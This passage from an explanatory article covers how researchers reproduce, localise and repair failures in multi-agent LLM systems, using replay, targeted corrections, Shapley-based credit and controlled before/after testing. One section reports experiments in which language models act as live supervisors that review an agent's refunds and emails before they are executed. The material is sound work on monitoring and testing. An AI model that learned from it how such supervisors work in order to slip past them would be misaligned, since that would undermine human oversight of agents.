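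Luan and colleagues measured how much replay helps to reproduce a failure. They replayed each failed run up to the step their annotators had marked, then let it continue unchanged. The same failure occurred in 80.78% of these replays, compared with 67.97% of plain reruns. It occurred in all three attempts for 52.43% of cases with replay and 41.42% with plain reruns.

The recorded part matched the original exactly every time, so the remaining differences came from the live part or from errors by the judge model that decided whether two failures were the same. In 71% of the cases, only two or three recorded events came before the marked step, so replay held little fixed. Replay's advantage was about 10 points in those cases and about 26 points when at least nine recorded events came before the marked step. Replay is therefore most useful when the suspected step comes late in a long run.

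### One targeted change against blind reruns

Luan and colleagues next tested whether a change at a suspicious step could repair the failures. They used simple rules to flag four symptoms: breaking a requirement of the task, repeating work without progress, continuing despite an unresolved error, and acting inconsistently with the plan. A judge model confirmed or rejected each flag without seeing the correct answer. SymTrace then replayed the run up to the first step with a high enough score and prompted the agent to reconsider, giving it the symptom and the evidence for it.

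| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Specific advice at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |
| Restart from scratch | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Restart after reflecting on the failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Restart with a critic's instructions | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| General advice at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| General advice at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |

The targeted change had the highest repair rates in all three frameworks, from 16% in AG2 to 25% in CrewAI, even though it had only one attempt. But unlike the change at a random step, it came at a chosen step and included advice about a specific symptom. Luan and colleagues tested these two differences together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Giving general advice at the suspicious step would have helped to separate their effects.

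"Repaired" here means that the benchmark accepted the answer, so a lucky guess like the one about Chicago could count as a repair under any of these methods. The experiment also used only one model, and four out of five failures remained.

### Do other experiments agree?

An earlier study, *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025), tested Magentic-One running on GPT-4o and found similar repair rates on web tasks. Magentic-One often makes a new plan when the old one fails, so one run can contain several attempts, each with its own mistake. DoVer asks a model to name a suspected mistake in each attempt, edits the orchestrator's plan or its message to another agent, and reruns the system three times from that point.

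DoVer counts a suspicion as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed, and as refuted if the agents carried out the change in at least two reruns but made little or no progress. Most of the others are inconclusive, often because the agents did not follow the instructions in the edited message.

| Tasks | Edited attempts | Successful reruns | Validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
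| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 17.6% | 16% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 35% | 24% | 29% |

The remaining suspicions were partly validated. Two examples show why it is worth separating refuted from inconclusive results. In one run, DoVer suspected that the web agent had failed to find a data file and told it to open the file. The agent did so and the run still failed, which refuted the suspicion. The agent had already opened the file in the original run. In another run, DoVer told the web agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time and never reached the references. The suspicion remained untested because the agent lacked the necessary tool. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, three previously inconclusive cases became solvable.

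Ma, Zhang and colleagues found, as Luan and colleagues did, that self-criticism at the end of a run did not help. Two such methods repaired none of 26 failed GAIA runs. On maths problems in AG2, 49% of DoVer's reruns succeeded, while SymTrace repaired 16% of AG2's web failures. The models and methods differed, but the gap suggests that repair rates depend heavily on the tasks. DoVer also had no control runs that repeated the suspected step unchanged, so some of its successes may have been luck.

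*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), an October study of single agents, included this control. The agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock in the simulated back office of an online shop. Because the simulation is deterministic, the researchers could restore its exact state before any step. They gave 62 failed runs to 13 models, each of which could replace one action. The original agent then continued five times from the new action and five times from its own.

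The score is the difference between the two success rates. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 percentage points, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after adjustment for the number of comparisons. When the researchers picked a step at random and repeated the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without the control, a useless correction could have appeared to repair more than a quarter of the runs.

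In one case, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and sent an incomplete email. The 13 models proposed different corrections:

| Correction | Models | Successes with the correction | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 | 9 | 4 or 5 out of 5 | 1 out of 5 |
| Look up an order at step 34 | 3 | 1 to 3 out of 5 | 0 out of 5 |
| Change a refund at step 42 | 1 | 0 out of 5 | 3 out of 5 |

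The changed refund made the run worse, which a comparison with the failed run alone would not have shown. Corrections at two different steps helped, so a successful correction shows where someone can repair a run, but not necessarily where the problem started.

### When changing one step affects the others

Repeating a step also reruns every later agent, which may then act differently. If an investigator reruns the planner's first request in the Veldra run, the searcher may open the right report this time, and the planner will seem partly responsible. Shah solves this by looking for the latest step at which a fresh attempt still improves the outcome. Rerunning the searcher can save the run but rerunning only the analyst can't, so the searcher is responsible under this rule.

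The rule works poorly when a failure requires two faults. Suppose Veldra's checker can catch a wrong year, so the run fails only if the searcher opens the wrong report and the checker misses the error. Each fault occurs in 30% of fresh attempts. If the searcher tries again while the checker's recorded mistake is kept, the failure rate falls from 100% to 30%, a drop of 70 points. Rerunning only the checker has the same effect. The two drops add up to 140 points, but rerunning both agents lowers the failure rate by only 91 points, to $0.3^2 = 9\%$.

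Shah divides the credit with the Shapley value, which averages a step's effect over every order in which the steps could get their fresh attempt. If the searcher goes first, its effect is 0.70. If it goes second, the failure rate falls only from 0.30 to 0.09, an effect of 0.21. Its share is therefore

$$\frac{0.70 + 0.21}{2} = 0.455,$$

and the checker's is the same. The shares now add up to the correct total of 0.91. On an artificial run with the same total, Shah's program estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45. Shah validated the method only on artificial runs, where the true causes were known.

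These replays take a lot of computation. Testing two possible changes at each of 20 steps, with five runs per change, takes 200 continuations even without controls. Cha and colleagues point out that the computation needed rises in proportion to the number of candidate steps, so it makes sense to shorten the list first. Asking a model to predict what would have happened takes less computation, but the prediction remains unconfirmed until someone runs the system. *CausalFlow* (2026) reruns repaired programming and maths tasks but relies on a model's predictions for web browsing.

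### From a corrected run to a lasting repair

Correcting the searcher's choice in a recorded run doesn't help the next user, who still gets the old system. A lasting repair changes the agents' instructions, tools or organisation.

Cemri and colleagues tried two such repairs on ChatDev, the simulated software company, running on GPT-4o. The first clarified the agents' roles. The product officer had sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive agreed, so the new prompts let only the more senior agent end it. They also told the tester to look for unusual cases. The second repair added a check of the work against the original goal. The work went back to the team until the technology officer confirmed that the team had dealt with every review, or until the team reached the maximum number of rounds.

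Cemri and colleagues also tested new prompts and a new set of roles in AG2. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| System and tasks | Original | New prompts | New organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 small programs | 25.0 | 34.4 | 40.6 |
| ChatDev, short exercises (HumanEval) | 89.6 | 90.3 | 91.5 |
| AG2 with GPT-4, 200 maths problems | 84.8 | 89.8 | 85.5 |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, 200 maths problems | 84.3 | 89.0 | 88.8 |

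The original version of ChatDev got 8 of the 32 programs correct. The two revised versions got 11 and 13, gains of 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points. If the new organisation made no difference, a gap of at least five programs would still appear by chance about 30% of the time. On HumanEval, where ChatDev already did well, little changed.

The AG2 results are more reliable because Cemri and colleagues repeated each test six times. Better prompts for the two existing agents raised accuracy by about five points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Replacing those agents with three specialists (a solver, a coder and a verifier) helped with GPT-4o, but its effect with GPT-4 was not statistically significant. With either model, the larger team did no better than the two agents with better prompts. Improving the prompts before adding an agent is therefore sensible, as is testing whether the system does just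 as well with fewer agents.

Another common repair is to make agents hand off information in a fixed format, like the one that would have made Veldra's searcher state the year. In IBM's system CUGA, Mulian and colleagues found a message that called a field "applications" when the receiving agent's prompt expected "available_apps". They made the names consistent across prompts and corrected examples that contradicted the instructions.

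None of these repairs can supply evidence that the system lacks. In the Chicago case, developers could add a tool that reads dynamic pages. Until they do, the system should stop, report that it has no observations, and let a person decide whether to provide the data or accept an estimate.

Reviewing hard-to-undo actions before they are carried out can also prevent damage. Canale and Soulis tested language models as live supervisors. The supervisor saw every refund, cancellation or email before the agent carried it out, and could replace one action per run. Gemini 3.8 Flash raised the success rate of runs heading for failure by 45.5 percentage points and interfered with only 2 of 25 runs that were going to succeed. GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matched Gemini at diagnosing the failures afterwards, with a gain of 45.2 points, but it gained only 30.6 points as a live supervisor. Developers therefore need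 to test a supervisor on live runs, even if it is good at explaining old failures. The experiment did not include human reviewers.

### A procedure for accepting a fix

A repair affects every later run, so it needs a broader test than the suspicion that led to it:

1. Choose the test cases before writing the repair. Include the recorded failure, similar tasks, tasks that already work, and tasks where the right response is to stop. Keep some of them hidden from the person writing the repair.
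2. Decide how to grade the runs, and require evidence as well as a correct answer. A guess of 30% without weather data should fail.
3. Replay the recorded failure with the repaired part running live.
4. Run the old and new versions several times on every case, with the same model, tools and budget. The old version is the unchanged control group.
5. Compare the two versions case by case, counting losses as well as gains.
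6. Read traces from the new version, including successful ones, to find new failures. Compare cost, running time and unnecessary stops too.
7. Keep the cases, and repeat the test whenever the model, prompts or tools change.

Replaying too much in step 3 can hide the effect of a repair. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) gives the example of a request to sell about 1,000 dollars' worth of shares, which a trading tool misread as 1,000 shares worth about 190,000 dollars. The repair adds a limit on the value of a trade. If the test replays every recorded result, including the tool's, it will report the same sale after the repair, because the new code never runs. Chronicle instead replays the model's request and runs the tool live, so the new limit can block the sale.

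Chronicle's tests failed on the old code and passed on the repaired code in all six incidents that Chawla and Koul created. When the researchers inserted 192 small changes into the repaired tools, these tests detected 51, while full replay detected none. Most of the undetected changes made no difference on the recorded input. Developers still need other test cases because a test built from one incident covers only that incident's input, and these incidents were short runs with simulated models.

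The number of runs in step 4 can depend on how much the system varies. *AgentAssay* (2026) reports that this reduces the number of trials for stable agents by a factor of four to seven. The control group has to run on the same cases as the repaired version, because if developers rerun only the tasks that failed before, some will succeed by chance and even a useless repair will seem to help.

Mulian and colleagues' results on 204 web tasks show how to do the comparison in step 5. With GPT-4o, 93 tasks succeeded both before and after the new prompts, 10 succeeded only afterwards, and 1 succeeded only before. The evidence for a change comes from the 11 tasks whose result differed. If the prompts had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 1 would be

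$$2 \times \frac{1 + 11}{2^{11}} \approx 0.012.$$

With Llama 4 Maverick, the new prompts gained 12 tasks and lost 4. If the prompts made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the evidence is weaker even though the number of gains is higher. The traces of the four lost tasks are the first to read in step 6, since the new prompts may have broken something that used to work.

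Even a careful test can miss rare new failures. If a failure doesn't appear in 100 independent runs, it could still affect up to about 3% of runs, at the 95% confidence level. Developers therefore need to keep recording runs and checking a random sample of them after they release a repair.
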